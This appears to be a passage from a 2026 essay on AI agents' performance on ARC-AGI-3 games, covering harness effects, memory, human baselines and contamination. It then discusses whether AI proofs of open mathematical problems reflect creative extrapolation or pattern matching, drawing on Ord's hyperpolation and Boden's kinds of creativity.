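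*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that must attach a written prediction to every batch of actions, so that each batch also tests the agent's current theory. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent scored 85.1% on the same 25 games where the model had scored 13.3% in the foundation's harness. The computing budgets differed, so the comparison is only rough.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* credits Tycho with 100% on the public games by the end of July. Tycho can have a separate component write a program that imitates the game, then test the program and use it for planning. Another entry, Retrodict, requires a proposed rule to account for the recorded history of play before the agent uses it to make a real move. The scoring encourages this approach because, as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out, running a script over the log of earlier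 actions carries no penalty.

High scores on public games are weaker evidence than they look, because designers can study those games while they build the harness. ARC Prize reports that the developer of one leading entry in its open competition found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

A harness can also give a model the rules and goal of a game. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 with the help of manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A good manual removes the need to discover the rules or the goal, so this score mainly measures how well Gemini could apply them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the next version, scored 35% on the private games. The game sets and harnesses differ, but the contrast suggests that Gemini's main difficulty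 was finding out how the games worked. The same may have been true of Opus 4.7 when it failed to copy the picture in cd82.

### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives two sets of scores for the new model on the private games, one from each of two harnesses. The foundation's standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction.

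| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Higher reasoning effort helped a lot with the standard harness but very little with the adapter. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game before each move, and higher effort improves the reconstruction. Higher effort also cost less, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests.

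ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This must refer to the runs with the adapter. In the public games, from which Liu and colleagues analysed recordings for their think-aloud study, Astra completed only 137 of the 183 levels with the standard harness. It won 12 of the 25 games with that harness and all 25 with the adapter.

The recordings also suggest that Astra went wrong in the standard runs by losing track of rules it had correctly recognised. Liu and colleagues found that this happened with 55 of 221 recognised rules in the standard harness and 4 of 132 with the adapter. Opus 4.7 had lost track of the mirror rules in ar25 in the same way. However, the adapter's recordings contain much less visible reasoning, so they may not show every lapse.

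### Rules written in shorthand

Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models, according to ARC Prize. It wrote the rules as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for recording the game's state and planning moves.

The catalogue of rules that Liu and colleagues compiled for the game bp35 shows what such a model can look like. Under one rule, the player moves up if gravity points up and the cell above is clear. Under another, pressing left doesn't change the player's horizontal position if a solid block is in the way. A few dozen such rules can replace thousands of coloured cells, and they leave out everything on the screen that doesn't affect play.

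Other agents wrote down exact quantities. In the game tu93, an agent using Claude in a harness called OPINE-World described an enemy's patrol as five row numbers (16, 22, 28, 34 and 40) and a round trip of eight moves. If the enemy starts at row 16 and heads towards row 40, the agent can work out its position after 19 moves by subtracting two round trips, or 16 moves, and counting the remaining three steps to row 34. It can then plan a safe path without making exploratory moves.

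In a model of this kind, a rule such as "pressing left moves the player one cell left" does not depend on the goal the agent had when it learned the rule, whereas successor features, like the orchard robot's, depend on how the system used to act. When the next level sets a new target, the agent can therefore search for a new plan with the same rules. It still has to identify the target and have enough computing time for the search.

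People relied less on exact descriptions than models did. Liu and colleagues found that half of the 144 successful human runs included a rule with some details left open, compared with 14.3% of 119 successful runs by models in specialised harnesses. One person playing tu93 noticed that an enemy followed the player's path. The person planned to lead it on a detour without working out the delay in its movements. Exact descriptions work well in these games because the boards are small and nothing moves until the player acts. Liu and colleagues suggest testing agents in worlds too complex to model pixel by pixel, where they would have to rely on rough rules.

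### Hypotheses kept in files

ARC Prize's open competition shows how much agents could do without a commercial model. Entrants must publish their code, and their systems have no internet access during evaluation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights. To run the model on a single graphics card, Frieder removed some of its components and stored many of the remaining weights at three-bit precision.

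The agent proposes a rule, tests it with a short batch of actions, and records in a file whether the rule was confirmed or ruled out. In ka59, for example, it might propose that a click teleports the character, click on an empty cell, and record that the character stayed where it was. It also saves useful scripts. These files are stored outside the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, so the agent can resume a long game without repeating a failed experiment.

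No weights change in response to the test games, so the adaptation happens in context. But one of the ARC-AGI-3 submissions switched after six hours to weights that had received further RL training, so earlier practice may have improved how the model explores. Frieder's best submissions scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22 on the one for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices, and the scores don't show how much the files contributed.

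Written records can also preserve mistakes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that inferred a limit on its moves from a bar on the screen. The agent recorded this inference under "confirmed mechanics" and then treated it as fact. The label would have discouraged further tests even if the inference had been wrong.

In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games unrelated to ARC, Opus 5 made a mistake similar to Opus 4.7's untested belief about clicking in ka59. After one failed attempt to fuse gems, it concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems. It treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating the same plan. This single case does not show how often the problem occurs.

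*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) notes that a harness can make a model check its beliefs more often without helping it complete more levels. The checks use computation, added descriptions fill the context window, and exploratory moves lower the score, so an agent has to judge which beliefs are worth testing.

### The standing in December

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the leading models' scores with the standard harness. The table shows these scores beside those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

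| Model | Standard harness | Score in *Results* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The *Results* table does not name the harness, but its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their scores with provider adapters. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the standard harness and trails slightly in the other column. The top scores on the right are too close to the maximum to be much help in judging which model is best.

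Near-perfect scores on the games were still confined to a few models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on the games. Like GPT-5.6 Sol in July, both were far better at inferring rules from examples than at playing, although an unsuitable harness may account for part of the difference.

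In the open competition, Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. These systems worked under tighter limits than the commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the limits for ARC-AGI-3 as one graphics card, nine hours and no network connection.

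Tufa Labs had also led at the end of June, with an agent that treated each game as a programming problem and wrote and ran Python as it played. ARC Prize reports that the team found the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The agent deleted its oldest messages to keep playing, so it led the competition at that stage without a permanent memory.

### Whether memory is part of the ability

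Both the model and the harness had improved by the time of Astra's September result. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the harness. The adapter did make a large difference, but a harness alone cannot explain the score. OpenAI's two settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 62.7% on the private games without those settings.

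Whether the extra points a model scores with the adapter count as its own depends on what the adapter adds. It returns the model's earlier reasoning and contains no information about the games. Human players remember why they made their last move, but a model without the adapter loses its reasoning after each action and has only a list of moves and a short note to work from. Testing with the adapter is therefore a fairer way to find out whether a model can learn rules on one level and use them on the next.

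The standard harness also measures whether a model can tell what it will need later and write it down. This matters in practice because when an agent hands work to a colleague or resumes it after a month, its notes may be the only record. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap suggests it is much weaker at this than at playing with its reasoning intact, and Fable 5.2 may be better at it.

Bedi's manuals are clearly an aid, because another AI model had already discovered the rules and goals. Executable game models are harder to classify. An agent that decides to write one is using its own ability, much as GPT-5.4 did when it wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck. If the harness includes instructions to build and test one, its designer has supplied part of the strategy, though not the rules of the game.

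### What counts as human level

The foundation required just two people to beat each ARC-AGI-3 game, so it is only as a group that people can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's recordings of the public games that the average tester scored 48%. The recordings cover 342 attempts, and ARC Prize's results for each game add up to 145 complete wins, or 42%. All 10 people who tried the game r11l won it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

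The score uses a third standard, the median person, as its baseline. Late levels carry the most weight, and the baseline is demanding there because only people who finish a level have an action count for it. The baseline for the last level of bp35 must come from the two players who got that far.

ARC Prize slightly overstates what a 100% score means when it says that the model has matched or beaten the median person's efficiency on every level. A level can earn up to 115%, which can make up for a slower one. In a six-level game, a model that earned 115% on the first five levels would need only 62.5% on the sixth to average 100%, and it could earn that with about 26% more actions than the median person.

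Astra with the adapter did better than a typical tester by any of these standards. With the standard harness, it won 12 of the 25 public games (48%), close to the 42% of attempts that people won. So the same model can perform at roughly the human average or far above it, depending on whether it keeps its reasoning.

The human figures also depend on how the foundation ran its study. It tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions, paying about $130 plus $5 for each game solved. Stuck participants had little reason to persist, and some might have won with more time. The score also ignores the cost of a model's computation. If the private set still contained the 55 games the foundation used in the spring, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

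### Practice on similar games

Models had learned from earlier ARC tasks before 2026. ARC Prize (2025) reported that models used the correct ARC colours for the values in a grid although the prompt had not mentioned the colours. A model could learn that convention only from ARC material in its training data. This shows that the format was no longer new to the models, though it does not prove that they had memorised the test answers.

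The public ARC-AGI-3 games have been available since March 2026, and people and agents had submitted nearly a million scorecards for them by the time the foundation released its human recordings. A company could easily have trained on this material. But memorising the public games would not explain Astra's result, because Astra also scored between 98% and 100% on private games that share few mechanics with the public ones.

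Direct exposure to the private games is harder to rule out for commercial models, because the foundation has to send the frames to the companies' servers to test the models and had been doing so since the spring. There is no evidence that any company trained on the frames. The open competition is a useful check because its systems played hidden games without a network connection, and the best of them still scored 72.56%.

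Companies could also have trained their models on thousands of new games in the same style. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, RL and alignment, and any of that training could have included such games. This could explain part of the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, which was not due to an adapter. It probably does not explain all of the progress, because the July model already had much of the necessary ability: specialised harnesses had raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% or more on the public games.

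Even if practice on similar games explains the rise, the models still had to infer rules and goals they had not seen before. DeepMind's AdA did something comparable in XLand, but it failed when a task was too unlike those it had practised. The private scores show that the best models can handle new games in the ARC-AGI-3 style, but not how far outside that style the ability extends.

### Comparisons with familiar games

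Knowledge of other games also helps both people and models. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with things outside the game in 25.7% of successful human runs and 21.8% of successful runs by models in specialised harnesses. One agent compared lf52 to peg solitaire, in which pieces jump over one another, and another used Lights Out, a puzzle about switching cells on and off, to interpret ft09.

These percentages measure how often players mentioned a comparison, not whether it helped. The human recordings include only completed games, so there are no failed games to check them against. A comparison can also ruin a run, as GPT-5.5's fixation on Breakout did in ls20. A comparison's value depends on whether the player drops the parts that don't fit.

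Successful players corrected many of their mistakes. Models in specialised harnesses abandoned 451 of the 593 false rules they had accepted, and people abandoned 11 of 15. The totals don't fairly compare how many errors models and people made, because models write down many exact claims and people leave much unsaid. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model, made most of the classifications. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about when players had recognised a rule and found 97 correct.

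Human players recognised 4.0% of the rules in their runs before seeing them take effect, compared with between 5.6% and 13.2% for the model configurations. This early recognition could come from the look of the first screen, an earlier level or exposure during training. Players usually recognised a rule only after it had operated in the game, so prior knowledge alone did not reveal most of the rules.

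Models in specialised harnesses also considered several possible goals. In 79 of the 83 cases where they said the goal was unknown, they named at least one candidate, while people did so in 36 of 57 such cases. In the game ar25, an agent using Claude noted that the goal was unknown, considered whether it had to align a shape with a target or fit the shape into a template, and used the game's responses to find out.

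Liu and colleagues propose future games whose rules contradict common sense, so that comparisons with familiar things would mislead the player. They also point to WorldTest, which lets an agent explore a world before giving it separate tasks there. WorldTest can therefore measure whether an agent can use what it has learned for a goal it did not have while learning. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, an agent looks for the rules and the way to win at the same time.

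## Whether this is creative extrapolation or pattern matching

A model that wins an unfamiliar game has worked out rules and a goal that nobody gave it. It is still unclear whether to call this creative extrapolation or elaborate pattern matching. The same question applies to the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Both phrases have several meanings, and three cases help compare them: a familiar game with its goal reversed, such as poker played to lose; an unfamiliar game with no stated goal, such as those in ARC-AGI-3; and the proof of an open problem.

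### Inside and outside the data

Interpolation means estimating between known examples, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. When only one quantity varies, the difference is obvious. If we have measured how much sugar dissolves in water at 20, 40 and 60 degrees, an estimate for 50 degrees is interpolation and an estimate for 90 degrees is extrapolation.

When each example consists of many numbers, the usual definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the known points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull requires interpolation, and one outside it requires extrapolation.

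In high dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the old examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose each example consists of 100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance of an example from the centre is the sum of 100 squares that average 1, so a typical example lies about 10 units out. Along a line from the centre through a new example, the positions of the old examples follow the same bell curve as each measurement. A weighted average of the old examples cannot lie further along this line than the furthest of them, so the new example can be inside the hull only if some old example lies at least 10 standard deviations along the line. The chance of this is about 8 in a trillion trillion for each old example, and less than 1 in 100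 billion even with a trillion old examples.

If each example had one measurement and there were a thousand old examples, a new example would fall outside the range of the old ones only 0.2% of the time.

Measurements in real data are not independent, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, still argue from theory and experiments that interpolation almost never happens in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions. They conclude that the usual definition of interpolation is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

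By this definition, recognising a new photograph of a cat is extrapolation, and so is recognising an old photograph with a little random noise added, although a system could do that by looking up the stored original. Reversing a goal, learning an unfamiliar game and proving a theorem also count once each is written as a long list of numbers, so the definition does not distinguish them from simple lookup.

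### Directions in which the data never vary

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the hull into two parts, using weighted sums of the known points with weights that add up to 1. Interpolation is estimation at points given by sums whose weights are all between 0 and 1, which lie among the known points. Extrapolation uses some weights that are negative or greater than 1, so the sum can lie beyond the known points, but only in directions in which they already differ. With known points at 1 and 3, for example, ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 gives 2, which is interpolation, and −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 gives 5, which is extrapolation. Ord's new term, hyperpolation, covers the points that no such sum can reach, because they lie in a direction in which the data never vary.

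Suppose we measure the height z of a surface only along the line y = 0 and find that z = x². We want to know the height one step off the line, but many surfaces fit the measurements perfectly.

| Surface | Height at x = 2, y = 0 | Height at x = 2, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z = x² | 4 | 4 |
| z = x² + y² | 4 | 5 |
| z = x² − y² | 4 | 3 |
| z = x²(1 + y) | 4 | 8 |

We could not distinguish these surfaces by taking more measurements along the line, so we need some other reason to choose x² + y², such as symmetry. If we know that someone turned the object on a lathe, its height depends only on the distance r from the centre. Along the line, r is the size of x and the height is x², so the height is r² everywhere, which equals x² + y².

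In Ord's own example, the data suggest the symmetry. A curve has the formula cos(√(x² + 400)), with an unexplained 400. If we treat the curve as a slice of a surface along the line y = −20, we can replace 400 with y², and the whole surface becomes cos(r), a circular ripple. The surface is simpler than the slice because the arbitrary number is gone. Extending the curve this way gives a height of 1 at the centre of the ripple, whereas copying the slice sideways would give cos(20), or about 0.41.

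The line in the ripple example also misses the centre, so it crosses the ripple at many angles and distances, which gives some evidence that the angle doesn't matter. In the bowl example, the line y = 0 runs through the centre and covers only two directions from it, and r² is no simpler than x². Ord suggests that the data may favour something other than copying the slice sideways only when the whole is simpler than the slice. By that standard, someone who guessed x² + y² without knowing about the lathe would be right only by luck.

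We can classify a change of goal in the same way. Give each task two coordinates, one for the game (0 for blackjack, 1 for poker) and one for the goal (0 for winning, 1 for losing). A system has practised winning at blackjack, losing at blackjack and winning at poker, which are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). It can reach losing at poker as

(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1)

The weights are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, so this is extrapolation. If every game in training had rewarded winning, the second coordinate would always have been 0, and losing at poker would require hyperpolation.

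Lampinen and McClelland's network had practised losing at other card games, so its success at losing poker was extrapolation in Ord's sense. But the version that worked from verbal descriptions alone did no better than chance on the same task. "Extrapolation" describes where a task lies relative to the training data, and systems can differ widely in how well they perform the same task. A large language model's training data includes descriptions of games that people play to lose, so the goal has almost certainly varied somewhere in that data.

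A single extra measurement at y = 0.001 would also turn the guess about the bowl from hyperpolation into extrapolation, because the data would then vary in both directions. But that measurement would have to be accurate to about one part in four million to tell x² from x² + y² at x = 2. Ord leaves open whether a few examples just off the line would help much in practice.

Ord also describes systems that predict a short film from a single photograph. A photograph contains no information about how its pixels change over time, so predicting the next second from the photograph alone is hyperpolation. But the system has learned how scenes usually develop by training on many films. In Ord's terms, most systems learn a generalisation, while these learn to generalise, presumably mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from their training films.

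How far a model extrapolates when it guesses the goal of an unfamiliar game depends on whether the guess is compared with that game or with the model's training. The opening frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game does not show how the game ends, so a player that guesses the goal goes well beyond what it has seen of that game. But a model trained on thousands of other games may have learned what goals games tend to have and how to test for them, in which case the guess is a much smaller step beyond its training.

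### Combining, exploring and changing a space of ideas

Coordinates describe heights and pixels better than they describe ideas. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined three kinds of creativity without using coordinates. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted style or set of rules, as when a chess player finds a new opening. Transformational creativity changes those rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed non-Euclidean geometry.

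Someone who notices that the number game of adding up to 15 is really noughts and crosses has combined two familiar ideas. Playing the misère version well is exploration, because the player tries moves and replies exactly as before but scores the endings differently.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The designer of an ARC-AGI-3 game already knows its rules and goal, so a player's discovery of them is new only in the first sense. A proof of an open problem is new in both senses if nobody had found the argument before.

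Boden's scheme is weakest in defining where a "space" ends. A proof can transform the space of methods that people in a field were using, but not the space of valid proofs, because every valid proof follows from a small set of axioms. Whether a proof transforms the space of methods depends on how widely we define that space, and specialists can disagree about that.

### The case for pattern matching

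In the narrow sense, pattern matching means finding a stored example that resembles the question and reusing its answer. A system that does this should keep giving the old rule's answer after the rule changes, and it should do better in conditions that are common in its training data. Earlier experiments found both effects. Some models multiplied first after reading that addition came first, and some added more accurately in base 16 than in base 11.

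In the broad sense, pattern matching means applying any learned regularity. This covers nearly everything people do too, so it can't distinguish a model from a mathematician.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues in its design report, *ARC-AGI-3*, that models that answer without a stage of reasoning can only memorise patterns and retrieve mixtures of them. It argues that reasoning models can do more, and can automate work in any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. The foundation infers that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge, whereas a person's does not. On this view, models still rely on training for each kind of task, but they now store chains of reasoning instead of answers.

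The report also describes how training could make a test look harder than it is. A developer asks a model to invent tasks like those in the test, has it solve them, keeps the solutions that an automatic check accepts, and trains the model on the reasoning behind them. After millions of rounds, every test task is so similar to some of the practice tasks that the model hardly needs to adapt. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it.

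Human reasoning depends on knowledge too, which weakens the contrast between people and models. Nobody proves theorems in a field they have never studied, and people do well at the foundation's games partly because the games rely on things everyone learns in childhood. But a difference remains, since people need far less practice than the training loop provides.

A more serious difficulty is measuring "enough knowledge". If success in a domain is the only evidence that a model has enough knowledge of it, no result could count against the argument. An independent measure, such as the amount of text about a subject, makes the argument testable. GitHub has hardly any projects in the Shakespeare programming language, yet GPT-5.4 solved every test problem in it once it could run its programs. A defender of the argument could reasonably answer that the model had learned the algorithms well from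 other languages and that running a program gives exact feedback, but this broadens "the domain" from one language to programming as a whole.

Results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to explain as pattern matching, because the best models now score nearly 100% on games that have few mechanics in common with any public ones. A player learns whether it has won only at the end of a level, but each new frame gives it exact feedback on its prediction about the last action. This let agents write and correct their own models of a game. Even if the companies trained their models on many similar games, a model evidently does not need to know a particular game's rules in advance.

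Exact feedback can also accompany highly original work. Ord asks how evolution, starting from single-celled life, could specify something as new as an eye or a wing, and separately how the result could be tested. Random changes to DNA make the first possible, because enough small changes to its four-letter code can spell out any organism. Survival provides the test. A system that writes proofs works similarly. Its symbols can express arguments that nobody has made, and a checker rejects those that fail. The checker explains how the system can identify a good idea, but doesn't show whether the idea is new.

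In April 2026 the foundation still thought that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. Ord had reached a similar judgement in 2024, citing the apparent lack of any new results in mathematics or science from general-purpose models. Both judgements predate the developments in mathematics later in 2026.

### Open problems solved in 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

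Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This rules out one simple explanation of the wave of AI results, that AI systems mainly find counterexamples because computers can test candidates quickly and a single counterexample disproves a general claim. We can infer little about originality from the comparison, since a counterexample can require a remarkable construction and a proof can follow a routine method.

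Many of the results came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's claims about them. The model had fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. For 42%, there was a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

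OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at between $100 and $1,000. With that amount of computing, the model cannot have tried anything like every possible argument. It must have had some way of choosing promising ones, whether it learned this from published proofs or from practice with a checker.

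OpenAI included the prompts for only ten of the proofs, together with summaries of what the model had tried. For the others, mathematicians have to judge a method's originality from the finished paper.

### How new the methods are

A result can astonish specialists without requiring a new kind of argument, and some of the proofs look like combinations of existing methods. One concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out across an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues quote a commenter who found "nothing much" original in the method, and the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution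 as making two existing ways of comparing quantities compatible.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered mathematicians' responses in the days after the release. One of them, Roman Sauer, has often relied on a single trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarked that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks each, which they apply skilfully again and again. If so, much of what people call creativity in mathematics is applying a known trick in an unexpected place, which Boden would call combinational creativity.

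A proof about colouring the plane departs further from earlier work. The question is how many colours we need if any two points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Before 2018, mathematicians knew only that the answer was 4, 5, 6 or 7. That year, Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 by finding a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four colours. Other mathematicians then looked for smaller networks. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he first heard that OpenAI had ruled out 5, he assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger network.

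The proof has no such network. It first shows that if a valid colouring with five colours exists, then so does a better-behaved one, whose coloured regions have something like a well-defined area. It then shows that no well-behaved colouring with five colours exists. Kenneth Falconer had proved in 1981 that well-behaved colourings need at least five colours, but Gasarch considers it new to use them to reach a conclusion about all colourings. This is a change of strategy like those in OMEGA, where a small model's score had stayed near zero.

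Another proof in the release got around an obstacle in a similar way. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because the obvious approach needs a formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, and nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof doesn't need such a formula. But it depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote.

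The best candidate for transformation is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a way of writing a small piece of information as a much longer string so that a few spot checks can detect errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the model had invented a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, unlike those researchers normally use, and called it "some alien craziness".

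Moshkovitz sent these messages on the evening of the release, while she was still struggling to read the paper. She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. Aaronson noted that people then understood almost none of the 372 results. A method can seem alien because it is new or because the paper explains it badly, and Moshkovitz also complained about the writing.

### A counterexample too large to search for

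In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges we may have to follow to get from one corner of a polytope to another. Polytopes are the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and polyhedra. In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of edges is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. The polynomial version allowed a much higher limit, such as the number of faces squared, cubed, or raised to any other fixed power.

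Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the conjecture. Experts were still divided. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some expected it to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet on either.

The disproof is stronger than it had to be. It constructs polytopes whose corners remain extremely far apart even if each step can cross a whole face of fairly high dimension instead of a single edge. Huiberts, who relied on an AI system for this figure, puts the smallest in dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a number with about ten quintillion digits. No computer could find such an object by trying candidates, so the model had to reason about a whole family of polytopes that nobody could write down.

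It is harder to say how original the construction is. Huiberts had not read the proof when she wrote, and accepted the result because it came with a Lean check. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI did not disclose the prompt, how much computing it used or how much people steered the work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

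More is known about how people and AI divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean.

The starting point was an analogous version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs an auxiliary function with a zero repeated many times at every point of interest. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. This argument is hard to carry over to whole numbers because it uses derivatives to define repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

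Alpöge had recognised an argument in one of OpenAI's earlier results as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. By his account, he found a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond what he could do. Using the ideas from the simpler setting, the two of them tried to imitate repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

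Humans were therefore mostly responsible for choosing the problem and the guiding analogy, and the model did much of the technical work that made the analogy succeed. In Boden's terms, the proof combines Stepanov's idea with tools from a distant part of number theory. It could also transform the subject if other mathematicians can use its imitation of repeated zeros elsewhere.

There is no comparable doubt about whether the proof is correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four checks on all 175,187 files, including one with an independently written checker, and found no errors. Explaining the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but its main inequality still depended on 13 statements not proved in the guide, although the Lean version proves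 everything. He also began a list of the published results the proof uses. A complete list would help show which ideas are new.

### What the Navier–Stokes dispute implies

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

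The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) and *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) report his view that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

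In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, written with extensive help from AI. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, reports that the proof also has a version that a computer can check.

OpenAI's proof is correct however the dispute is settled, since a computer checked it. But the check doesn't show where the method came from, which affects what the proof shows about the model. If the agents found the method unaided, they showed that they could invent one, but if someone at OpenAI had heard which approach was promising and pointed them towards it, the agents showed that they could carry out an extremely difficult plan. Even a rumour that one approach is working can save the agents a great deal of searching through the many possible ones.

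This is a version of the contamination problem in tests of language models. A tester can keep benchmark answers private, but ideas about a famous problem circulate in talks, conversations and drafts before anyone publishes them. Outsiders could judge a claim of originality much better with a dated record of the prompts and the agents' failed attempts. A result that surprises specialists, such as the route to six colours, is less open to this doubt because the agents had no obvious rumour to follow.

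### The definitions applied to the three cases

| Definition | Poker played to lose | Unfamiliar game with no stated goal | Proof of an open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | Yes | Yes | Yes |
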